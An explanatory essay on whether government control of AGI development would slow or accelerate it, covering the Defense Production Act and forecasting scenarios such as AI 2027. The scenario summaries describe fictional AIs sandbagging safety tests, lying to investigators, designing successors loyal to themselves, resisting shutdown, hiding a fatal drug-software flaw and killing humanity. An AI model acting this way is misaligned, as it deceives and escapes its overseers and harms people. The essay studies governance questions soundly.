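# Would state control of AGI development slow or speed its deployment?

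## What would state control of AGI mean, and what would count as slower?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, and also the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A central fear about AGI is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Nobody knows how hard misalignment is to prevent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites Anthropic's view that preventing it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

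Several writers expect governments to take charge of AGI development at some point, but they disagree about what would follow. Some think the state would end the competition between companies and proceed carefully. Others think it would remove the commercial and legal limits on those companies and push ahead as if at war. The dispute is hard to settle while "state control" can mean anything from a required safety test to confiscation, and "slower" can refer to development, military use or public release. A workable definition of state control is any arrangement in which a government can decide whether anyone trains, uses or releases a frontier system.

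### From testing to ownership

The weakest form of government involvement is voluntary testing, in which a company lets government experts examine a model before release and report what they find. Officials learn a good deal this way, but they cannot stop the company or give it orders, so this is not state control in the strict sense. Compulsory reporting goes a little further. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which lasted until January 2025, required developers to notify the government of plans to train any model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to disclose the results of their safety tests. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the order did not require companies to run any particular test.

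Under licensing, a developer needs a permit to train or release a model. The regulator can refuse the permit or attach conditions, but it cannot make the company build anything, since a developer that dislikes the terms can choose not to proceed. Anthropic has proposed a draft bill that includes this kind of power. Ackerman (2026), a hostile critic, writes in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that regulators would block the release of a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

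Officials can use orders under existing law to forbid a sale or demand a delivery, one case at a time. They don't have to wait for new legislation, though the company can take them to court. The Commerce Department reportedly used such orders in June 2026, when it put export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them eighteen days later (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*).

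How much control a government gains by owning part of a company depends on the votes that come with its shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, describes small non-voting stakes, which would bring in money but no control. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to hold 50 percent of the big AI companies through a public fund with a role in steering the technology. With that many votes, a government could presumably replace a board and, through the board, delay a release or order a product. But Dolan notes in *Automatic for the people?* that it is unclear how a government shareholder would exert its influence. The ranking from weak to strong is therefore rough, since a licensing office that owns no shares can block a release and a treasury with a 5 percent non-voting stake cannot.

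A government can also favour one company with contracts, security clearances and priority access to computing power. The company comes to depend on this arrangement, so the government can demand a great deal of it. The government has little leverage over other companies unless it cuts off their access to chips or customers. The United States has so far spread its business among several companies. Harris and Cho count four with Defense Department contracts of up to 200 million dollars each in July 2025, and eight with agreements covering classified systems by May 2026.

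Hastings-Woodhouse analyses a single state project, in which the government brings AGI development together under its direct control. Officials decide what the project trains and who may use the result, and they must also prevent frontier training elsewhere to keep it the only project. The companies might keep their older products and data centres. Under full state ownership, the government takes over those too, along with the customers, pricing and losses. In principle, it can then stop or order almost anything, although its engineers can still resign.

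A state project and full state ownership are both nationalization in the ordinary sense. Soft nationalization means government control of private companies through licences, orders, contracts or shares.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War, comes up repeatedly in American arguments about existing law. The original Act had a title on requisitioning, which would have been the obvious instrument for a takeover, but it lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2025). Three titles remain. Title I contains the coercive powers, Title III lets the President expand production with loans, purchases and subsidies, and Title VII includes a power to gather information, which Biden used for his reporting rule.

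Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers within Title I. The first lets the government put its order for a product ahead of everyone else's. Agencies do this routinely, including for software, and the law on it is well established. Under the second, which is much broader, the President can require a company to accept a contract and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary for national defence. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. It has otherwise rarely used this power, and courts have hardly tested it.

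On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein, a law professor, points out that the threat could cover two different demands. One is for the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government would argue that this is an existing product on new terms. Anthropic would answer that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that the regulations by default let a company reject orders for things it does not supply. Rozenshtein finds neither argument decisive but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favors the government.

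If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the restraints from the model itself, the government's case would be weaker, because that looks much more like making a new product. The government could point to the Act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology. But the major questions doctrine, under which American courts distrust claims of vast power that rest on ambiguous wording, weighs against it. It is also unresolved whether training a model is speech, which the First Amendment would protect from compulsion.

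According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), before using Title I the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption of the civilian market. The scarcity requirement is a further difficulty, because it suits chips and data centres better than it suits a trained model, which anyone who holds it can copy.

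Title I is designed to get things made and offers no direct way to forbid a training run, but it might do so indirectly. If the President allocated enough of the country's computing power to a state project, nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, whatever the companies still legally owned. Hastings-Woodhouse describes this as a possible de facto ban, but adds that its feasibility is in dispute, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explains that Section 708 of the Act shields competitors from antitrust liability when they cooperate under an agreement that the President initiates and the Attorney General finds necessary for national defence. The Trump administration has used Section 708 for munitions and nuclear energy. AI companies could in principle use such an agreement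 to slow down together, or to pool their resources and go faster.

The future of these powers is unsettled. Most of them were due to expire on 30 September 2026. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend them for five years but limit the priority powers to declared emergencies and disasters. The administration turned to the Act again in October to raise fuel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026), so at least part of it was still in use after 30 September.

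The Act can still be useful to a government despite this legal doubt, because a company that cannot predict how a court would rule may give way before it does. Hegseth, however, dropped his threat within days and turned to other means of pressure, Lawfare reported. Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that in November 2026 defense officials discussed using the Act to press the board of the chip designer Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, a matter the law does not mention. Their leverage would have been the power to shift Nvidia's production towards military work. A Pentagon official denied that any such conversation took place, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act*.

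### Takeover or gradual control

In 2024 Cheng and Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, argued that the US government would probably apply piecemeal pressure and that a takeover was unlikely. They were answering forecasts of a new Manhattan Project, especially that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. They note that several frontier developers sit inside corporations worth more than a trillion dollars each, whose business plans depend on the AI division, so removing it would wreck shareholder value and bring years of resistance. They add that American policymakers have favoured private provision since the 1980s and credit competition for the country's lead. Their strongest argument is that the government does not need to own the developers to control them. It can combine oversight, limits on customers, security rules, control of computing power and shareholdings,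 adding more as its worries grow. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen such groups of measures and treat total nationalization as a last resort.

The obvious objection is that a frightened government would accept these drawbacks. If officials came to believe that AGI would decide the balance of world power, or that it might escape human control, a fall in share prices would not delay them for long. Cheng and Katzke accept that the right circumstances could produce a full takeover, but they reply that fear grows in stages, and that officials will have tried many lesser measures by the time they are frightened enough to take full control.

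Events in 2026 fit their account fairly well, since the US government pressured companies in several ways but took over none of them. This is only weak support for the account, because the concept is so broad. Kalash counts subsidies and dependence on government contracts as nationalization and concludes that it has already begun. The United States had moved only partway to nationalization by the stricter test of who decides on training, use and release.

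As of December 2026, private companies still build America's frontier AI systems, and the government has nationalized none of them. Some on the left now openly call for nationalization. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wants the public to take over the industry. In a follow-up, he rules out compensation and proposes using the Defense Production Act, although the Act lost its requisition title long ago. Free-market groups oppose government control in every form, from outright ownership to the equity stakes that some officials have discussed, as in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the Cato Institute, objects that the Act has already become a general tool of presidential intervention.

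The companies' own position is less clear. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI both want more government involvement, but neither asks for nationalization. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Altman did say in March that it "might be better if building AGI" were a government project, but he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

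### Slower at what?

State control can push the speed of development, internal use and public release in different directions. Development speed is how fast anyone builds more capable systems. Internal use begins when the developer, or a government or military body, starts working with a system, before or without public release. Public release makes the system available to outside customers or to everyone. For each of these, "slower" means slower than private companies would have been in the same circumstances, including any pauses they would have made on their own.

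People outside the industry mostly see public release, but its timing is a good measure of caution for only some dangers. Delaying release keeps criminals from misusing a model because they cannot reach it. But Hastings-Woodhouse points out that catastrophic risks can arise earlier, during training or internal use, when a thief might steal the model, its own developers might misuse it, or it might escape human control. A government does not reduce the risk of losing control of its AI by keeping it secret.

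State control could slow public release while speeding up military use. In an invented example, a private company finishes training a system and releases it to the public six months later, and the armed forces adopt it after a year. A state project finishes an identical system on the same day, but delays public release by a year and starts military use six months earlier.

| Months after training ends | Private company | State project |
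|---|---|---|
| Military use begins | 12 | 6 |
| Public release | 6 | 18 |

Development speed is the same in both cases. Deployment under the state project is a year slower for an office worker whose job the system might take, or for a terrorist looking for help with a weapon. It is six months faster for anyone worried about unreliable AI in military operations, and testers have half as long to find faults before the armed forces depend on the system. Under the company, the public has used the model for six months before the military adopts it, so many people outside have had the chance to discover what goes wrong. Under the state project, soldiers are the first users, a year ahead of everyone else. If the project also trains the next model on chips that would have served paying customers, development speeds up as well.

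So the project is slower in the sense most newspapers would report, but faster in a sense that matters a good deal for misalignment. An answer to whether it is "slower" has to specify what it is slower at and for whom.

A project's willingness to stop is separate from all three speeds. Suppose that in the third month testers find signs that the system conceals its mistakes. Of two projects with identical timetables, one might halt until it understands the problem while the other keeps to its date for military use. A slow project may be slow only because of security clearances and purchasing rules, and its leaders may be quite unwilling to stop, while a fast project can have good procedures for stopping. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes several for a state project: risk thresholds beyond which work must halt, emergency pauses that technical staff as well as leaders can call, and checkpoints that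 the project may pass only after making a positive case for safety. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to refuse the training of a new model, a decision that would otherwise stay with the people who had promised to deliver the model.

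## Which scenarios have the state slow down, and which have it race?

A government that can stop an AI project may choose not to. Several groups of forecasters have tried to work out what a government would decide by writing scenarios, dated stories that run from the present to AGI and beyond. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has two endings: one in which American officials press on and an AI eventually kills everyone, and one in which they slow down and people survive. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that has since published two more scenarios on the same theme.

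### The vote in AI 2027

The story follows two invented rival companies, OpenBrain in the US and DeepCent in China. The US government gives OpenBrain a defence contract in late 2026. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of the company's models, and someone in the administration suggests nationalization, but the President's advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it and he settles for tighter security. By May everyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance, and some of the employees most worried about safety lose their jobs because the government fears they will leak. So state control grows for months before anyone considers slowing down, and one of its early effects is to remove people who would have argued for a slowdown.

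In September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human. Its 300,000 copies make about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. The safety team suspects but can't prove that Agent-4 is misaligned. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety tasks, which could mean the model had been deliberately doing those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and takeover, but the probes also give false alarms. Experiments with other models suggest that OpenBrain's methods would miss this kind of misalignment, but that isn't evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned.

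In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders call for a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. At OpenBrain's pace, two months is equivalent to several years of ordinary research. They add that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both seem far-fetched. The chief executive proposes a compromise, with extra safety training and better monitoring at almost full speed. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project adds that the people deciding stand to lose a lot of power if they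 slow down.

The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one ending and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing sides would reverse the result. The form of state control, the evidence and the Chinese threat are the same in both endings at this point.

### After a vote to continue

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. The committee soon gives it more freedom, including in military research, because it performs superbly and no disaster has happened.

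By then DeepCent has fallen to three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why America should stop while it is winning, and he agrees with them. A month earlier, the argument against stopping was that the lead was too narrow. Officials who reason this way will reject a pause whatever the size of their lead.

Agent-5 reaches the public in 2028, and the United States and China hand much of their military build-up to AI systems. The two countries' AIs then arrange a sham peace between their governments, under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both. This successor serves the AIs' aims, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

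### The slowdown ending also builds a national project

When the committee votes the other way, OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but cuts the shared memory through which its copies communicate, so that they have to message one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, making its team of experts about five times as large. The researchers question isolated copies about Agent-4's earlier work, and the copies, unable to agree on a story, tell contradictory lies. This persuades the leadership to shut the model down.

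The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up AI research only about 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. OpenBrain has spent October training a less capable model than the one it had in September, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

The President responds by centralizing AGI development. He uses the Defense Production Act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five next-largest American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent, against about 10 percent for DeepCent. The other companies' leaders accept token payments and do not sue, in return for places in the merged project, so the legal doubts about the Act never reach a court. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that such a transfer would be a political and legal nightmare if the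 chief executives resisted.

The slowdown ending therefore has far more state control than the race ending. In the race ending, the government keeps the Defense Production Act in reserve for an emergency and never carries out the merger. In the slowdown ending, America loses its lead by being cautious about one model, and the government concentrates the whole national effort to win it back. Within about two months, the government both slows Agent-4 and strengthens OpenBrain.

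The caution does not last long either. In February 2028 the President chooses to race to overpower China rather than make a deal with it or do nothing. In April, OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at everything. Some of the safety researchers beg for more time, since AIs wrote most of the tests used to judge it safe. They do not get more time, because DeepCent is close behind. The same argument had failed six months earlier, in October, when the state project was smaller and less powerful.

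The dates make the slowdown look smaller still. The AI Futures Project puts superintelligence at the end of 2027 in the race ending, so the vote to slow down delays it by about four months. Public release hardly moves. In the slowdown ending, the government announces superhuman AI and releases a smaller version in May 2028, while in the race ending the public has Agent-5 by about the middle of that year. Military use starts a few months later than in the race ending and then grows quickly, with the Pentagon getting new robots first. The delay leads to a different kind of system, one whose reasoning people could check while they worked out how to align its successors.

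China does not slow down in response. Its leaders fear America's advantage in computing power, so they want both sides to slow down and consider going to war if that doesn't happen. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an inspection agency, but the two governments don't trust each other enough to agree on any of them. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned, as Agent-4 was. It picks a safety method that won't slow it down, and the method fails. America's period of caution makes its own AI safer, but it leaves DeepCent in more of a hurry as it faces a merged American project five times its size.

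The two countries eventually sign a treaty that their AIs negotiated, and most people end up rich and safe under AIs that a small committee controls.

### When several companies are close together

*AI 2027* gives one American company a comfortable lead over the others. By the start of 2026 that looked wrong, and the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) begins with two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, one month behind OpenBrain. In this version Agent-4 also resists being shut down.

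The competition brings powerful systems to market earlier, since each company needs revenue to pay for more computing power. A hospital network uses a NeuroMorph model to update the software that dispenses its drugs. The model removes a safety check to make the program faster, and four patients in intensive care die. The model's records show that it had identified the danger and not reported it. Congress then requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy their models for national security testing and approves $1.5 billion for safety research. NeuroMorph raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 4 to 9 percent.

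When the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October 2027, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other under the department's supervision. The results are ambiguous, but government experts judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned. The President orders OpenBrain to terminate it and lets Elaris keep running Elara-3 under strict controls. This is a clearer case of a government stopping a frontier system than anything in *AI 2027*. The decision is also easier because the country already has another advanced model to fall back on. If the government had merged the companies around OpenBrain a year earlier, when OpenBrain was ahead, Elara-3 might not have existed.

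Once again, the state stops one AI and then pours resources into the next. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and by early November the United States has fallen behind China for the first time. The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, where more than 300,000 automated researchers work on improving Elara-3. A fifth of Elaris's computing power goes to safety, far more than OpenBrain ever devoted to it, but the aim is to overtake China.

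The real slowdown comes only after Agent-4 has spread to a dozen other countries, Iran has attacked an American-run data centre, and Russia and China have threatened nuclear retaliation. At the start of 2028, under a treaty, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. They later replace the ban on AI progress with a speed limit. Kokotajlo says this seems a bit too fast and too optimistic, and that America might instead have kept racing and won, or the world might have gone to war. He still takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's role-playing exercises.

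The scenario's author thinks that early commercial release might help make the state cautious, because unemployment and the hospital deaths have alerted the public and the government before the memo leaks. If he is right, a state project that kept its systems secret would lose one possible source of caution. One reader on the project's blog called this naive, arguing that people would forget four hospital deaths within days. He guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to change policy.

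### A slowdown by agreement

The AI Futures Project's third scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, is a recommendation, unlike the first two. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to slow down research, make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries.

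The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China that neither side can cheat on by much. Scott Alexander, who worked on both scenarios, explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres' electricity use, which would find an estimated 98.5 percent of them. The chips then go into licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.

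Both governments control AI development without taking over the companies or running a single national project. Private companies go on training and selling AI, but its capabilities may not exceed a ceiling, which both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most gifted humans. Companies and governments then use very large numbers of these AIs, inside guarded data centres, to work out how to make smarter AI safe.

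It is also far from a halt. Anyone in the world can use the permitted systems, and Alexander expects the economy to grow by more than 100 percent in some years. Of the three speeds, only the development of the most capable systems slows sharply. A customer in 2035 would have better AI than anyone has today, and would probably not feel that the government had slowed anything down.

The authors also worry about going too slowly. Arms-control treaties tend to break down within a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If China hid the missing 1.5 percent of its chips, they calculate it would need more than ten years to build something decisive with them. But better hardware and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too small to find. The authors therefore want to finish the safety work within a decade or two, before the agreement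 fails.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement questioned that last point. One argued that researchers who remain free to publish will probably find a method so efficient that controls on large data centres no longer matter. He wanted legal limits on sharing research. A defender of the plan replied that it does try to slow algorithmic progress. Another participant pointed out that if inspectors from both countries learned of such a method, each government could use it in secret. Some critics would prefer a delay of more than 25 years, and one of the plan's authors conceded that this might be better.

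Plan A is of limited use for predicting what governments will do. Alexander says that America makes only good choices in the scenario because the authors decided it would, while China and everyone else act in their own interests. Plan A therefore argues that China might accept a slowdown, but assumes that the United States would want one. America's actual decisions are better evidence of whether it would.

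### Projects that start as a race

In an older proposal, the state takes control to win the race with China. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could be trusted with superintelligence. He expected the companies to work with the state much as defence contractors do, and the leading researchers to move to a secure site. He wanted America to go fast, but he also thought a large lead over China would let the project give up some of that lead later to get safety right.

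The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is a useful test of Aschenbrenner's idea because it shows a project doing what he hoped for. OpenBrain uses up its two-month lead on safety work, so it can do this only once. It then needs other companies' computing power to regain the lead, and when the safety team asks for more time in April, the project refuses.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants an international halt to frontier AI, are more pessimistic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, they describe a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide. They consider this very dangerous, since the project could lose control of its AI or provoke a war. But they also suggest that a central project could later be easier to halt than several companies,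 because there would be only one organization to stop and the government would already be in charge of it. The scenarios partly support them. After the merger in *AI 2027*, a single order from the President could have ended American frontier development. He never gave that order, which suggests that centralizing development does little to bring about a halt unless the people in charge want one.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organizations control it. Geopolitical competition drives one of them. In another, called the Plateau, the arms race fades because progress stalls in 2026 and American and Chinese officials conclude that AI will not give either country a decisive military advantage. Both governments keep funding AI for cyber operations,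 but as one priority among many. In the other scenarios, governments believe the winner will dominate the world, which is why even a two-month lead matters to them.

In one ending of the Plateau, the technology improves again and hackers remove the safeguards from a freely downloadable model. After a wave of attacks, the US, the EU and China hurriedly ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These governments restrict public release directly, without a national project, and only after the model has spread and nobody can take it back.

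### What changes the outcome

Four of these scenarios tell the story in enough detail to compare step by step.

| | *AI 2027*, race | *AI 2027*, slowdown | Competing AIs | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of control | Joint committee of company and government | Joint committee, then a merger of US projects | Presidential orders, then a forced transfer of computing power | Private companies under a US–Chinese ceiling |
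| US lead over China | Two months, then three | Two months, then none, then regained | Lost after the shutdown, then narrowly regained | Ahead, then an agreed tie |
| Warning evidence | Circumstantial, leaked to the press | The same, then proof that Agent-4 lied | Hospital deaths, a leaked memo, official tests | Several alarming advances in AI |
| Rival's response | Offers a pause, which the US refuses | Keeps going and considers war, later signs a treaty | Uses the stolen model, later signs a treaty | Accepts a deal with inspections |
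| Development speed | Almost full speed | Slower for a few months, then fast | One model stopped, another sped up, then a worldwide halt | Superintelligence ten years later |
| Internal and military use | Expands from November 2027 | Expands from early 2028 | Elara-3 stays in use under controls | Continues in monitored data centres |
| Public release | By about mid-2028 | May 2028 | Early, because companies compete, then rationed under the treaty | Continues worldwide below the ceiling |

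The amount of state control does not explain which governments slow down. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the same controls are in place at the time of the vote, and afterwards the more cautious government takes over more of the industry. The strength of the evidence matters more, but it isn't a full explanation either, because the committee sees the same memo in both endings. An official finding seems more likely than a suspicion to make a government slow down. In the scenario with several companies, the President acts on a report from his own experts, which he would have found hard to ignore after the hospital deaths.

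Whether a state slows down also depends on which AIs it would have left. When Elara-3 is available, shutting down Agent-4 sets America back less than it sets back OpenBrain, which has to return to an older model and build a new one. The effect of a lead over the rival is less clear. A state with a small lead loses more by stopping, but a growing lead makes racing more attractive, and formal models of races treat this trade-off more carefully than a story can. In these scenarios, a state that stops one AI hurries to build the next unless its rival slows down too and each side can check on the other, and only then does a long slowdown happen.

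### How much luck the slowdown needs

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation. They then wrote a second ending from the same point, looking for the most likely way that humans could stay in control. They describe this ending as muddling through, helped by luck and by virtuous people who win power struggles, and say it makes optimistic assumptions about how hard alignment is. They do not recommend it as a plan, but they think the committee was right to slow down.

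The story depends on many things going right. The safety team has to catch Agent-4, and the authors think it very plausible that nobody would. Someone has to leak the memo, and six committee members have to vote against their own interest in keeping power. The rival companies have to give up their computing power quietly. Then the new safety methods have to work within a few months, and the committee has to refrain from using its superintelligence to take over the country. In later comments for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo admitted another weakness, which is that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He thinks a real system like it would probably resist.

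Any story that depends on this many steps is improbable. For example, if six independent steps each had a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance of all six happening would be about 12 percent. A safe outcome could still be more likely than that, because governments might reach it by another route. The race ending is also a long chain of events, and it is just as unlikely to happen exactly as written.

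A scenario can show whether a chain of steps is coherent and, if it isn't, where it fails. Kevin Frazier of Lawfare uses the term "scenario scrutiny" for testing a policy by spelling out how it would work in practice. This is useful because anyone who writes that the government "slows down AI" has to say what happens to the lead in the following month. *AI 2027* found that its cautious government needed a merger. The scenario with several companies ends in a treaty much like the one in *AI 2027*. Its author tried other endings but kept running into problems, and he could not tell whether his return to a treaty reflected something real or his own lack of imagination.

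The agreement between scenarios is also weak evidence, because the same people wrote several of them. The Centre for Future Generations brought in its own experts, but it also exchanged ideas informally with other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. Comparing two of the stories can't show which difference made the President order the shutdown, because the scenario with several companies changes both the number of rivals and Agent-4's behaviour, and also makes alignment slightly easier and the US government more competent.

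## Does one national project reduce the pressure to race?

Merging a country's AI companies would create a project stronger than any of the companies it replaced. People often start from this fact whether they expect a merger to slow development or speed it up. They disagree about what the project's leaders would do with the extra strength and how other countries would react.

### How a merger could slow development

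When several companies are close together, each knows it could lose first place by spending an extra month on testing. This creates race pressure, the incentive to take less care because a rival may get there first. A country with only one project would have much less of this pressure at home. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a merger is wise, considers this a key advantage of a state project. The project could adopt a single set of danger signs that trigger a halt, without worrying that the least careful company would benefit. She notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it.

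Merging companies into one national project may help less than it seems to. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), point out that teams inside one project can race each other, and that regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also leads companies to look for faults in one another's systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and make safer products where customers can tell the difference. A merger would remove much of their reason to do so.

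One project also puts a single authority in a position to order a stop, whereas a president who ordered five companies to stop might face a lawsuit from each. The project's leaders would still have to want to stop, as in *AI 2027*.

A merged project would have more computing power than any single company, so it might also pull further ahead of China. Hadshar and Davidson call it somewhat paradoxical that going faster early on could reduce racing later. They think the most valuable time to slow down is between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first becomes able to cause an existential catastrophe and researchers can learn the most from studying it.

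Suppose that American companies would reach human-level AI in month 24 and China in month 30. If pooling the companies' chips brings the American date forward to month 18, the project can pause for almost a year instead of almost six months and still be ahead when it resumes. Pooling adds no time overall, because the date by which the project must resume still depends on China's pace, but it moves six months from before human-level AI to after it, when there is a dangerous system to work on.

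Only governments can sign treaties. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states could avoid a race to superintelligence if each could check that the other had no project to build it. They think such a project would look quite different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have historically worked under those conditions. This is a reason for governments to be involved, but a weak reason for a merger, since the treaty in Plan A works without one.

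### How it could speed development up

The extra computing power that creates the lead also makes development faster. Five companies that each train their own frontier model do much of the same work five times. A merged project could put all of their chips into one larger training run, or into many more experiments.

A national project would also need customers less. A private company uses many of its chips to serve paying users and must keep investors convinced that its spending will pay off. A publicly funded project could move those chips to research and continue through a year of poor sales. Some of this gain might be lost, because a state project would probably be more bureaucratic and fewer competing teams may produce fewer new ideas.

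China might respond by merging its own projects. If it did so more efficiently than the United States, the American lead would shrink. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might try harder to steal the American project's models, or try to delay the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

A national project's original purpose could also make it harder to pause. Legislators need a reason to pay for something this expensive, and the most likely one is to beat China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The head of such a program would struggle to tell Congress that it had reached the crucial stage first and now intended to stop. Hadshar and Davidson think this could make a pause less likely even if the merger gave the country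 a larger lead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how a team's lead relates to its caution, which later researchers have extended. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety is *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

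Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this result without the algebra, but it takes only a few steps. Call the lead Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability *s* − Δ, so that is roughly what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival is indifferent when

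*s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = Δ/*e*.

The leader would run a risk for no benefit if it took less care than this, but if it took any more, the rival would gain by overtaking it.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the top row, the rival could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it. Losing is worth the same (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to try. Doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety, but doubling the rival's enmity as well would leave the leader's safety at 0.4. Because the formula uses the rival's enmity, the leader's caution depends on how much the rival fears losing to it. A project that announces it will use AI to dominate other countries is likely to increase that fear.

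The model can also show the effect of a merger. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but the formula still works if enmity differs between rivals. Suppose two American companies are 0.1 apart and a Chinese project is 0.3 behind the leader. The second American company's enmity towards the leader is 0.5, and the Chinese project's is 1.

| Situation | Gap to the rival that limits the leader | That rival's enmity | Leader's safety |
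|---|---|---|---|
| Two American companies, one Chinese project | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Merger, nobody gets faster | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Merger, pooled chips double the lead over China | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Merger, China responds and narrows the gap | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

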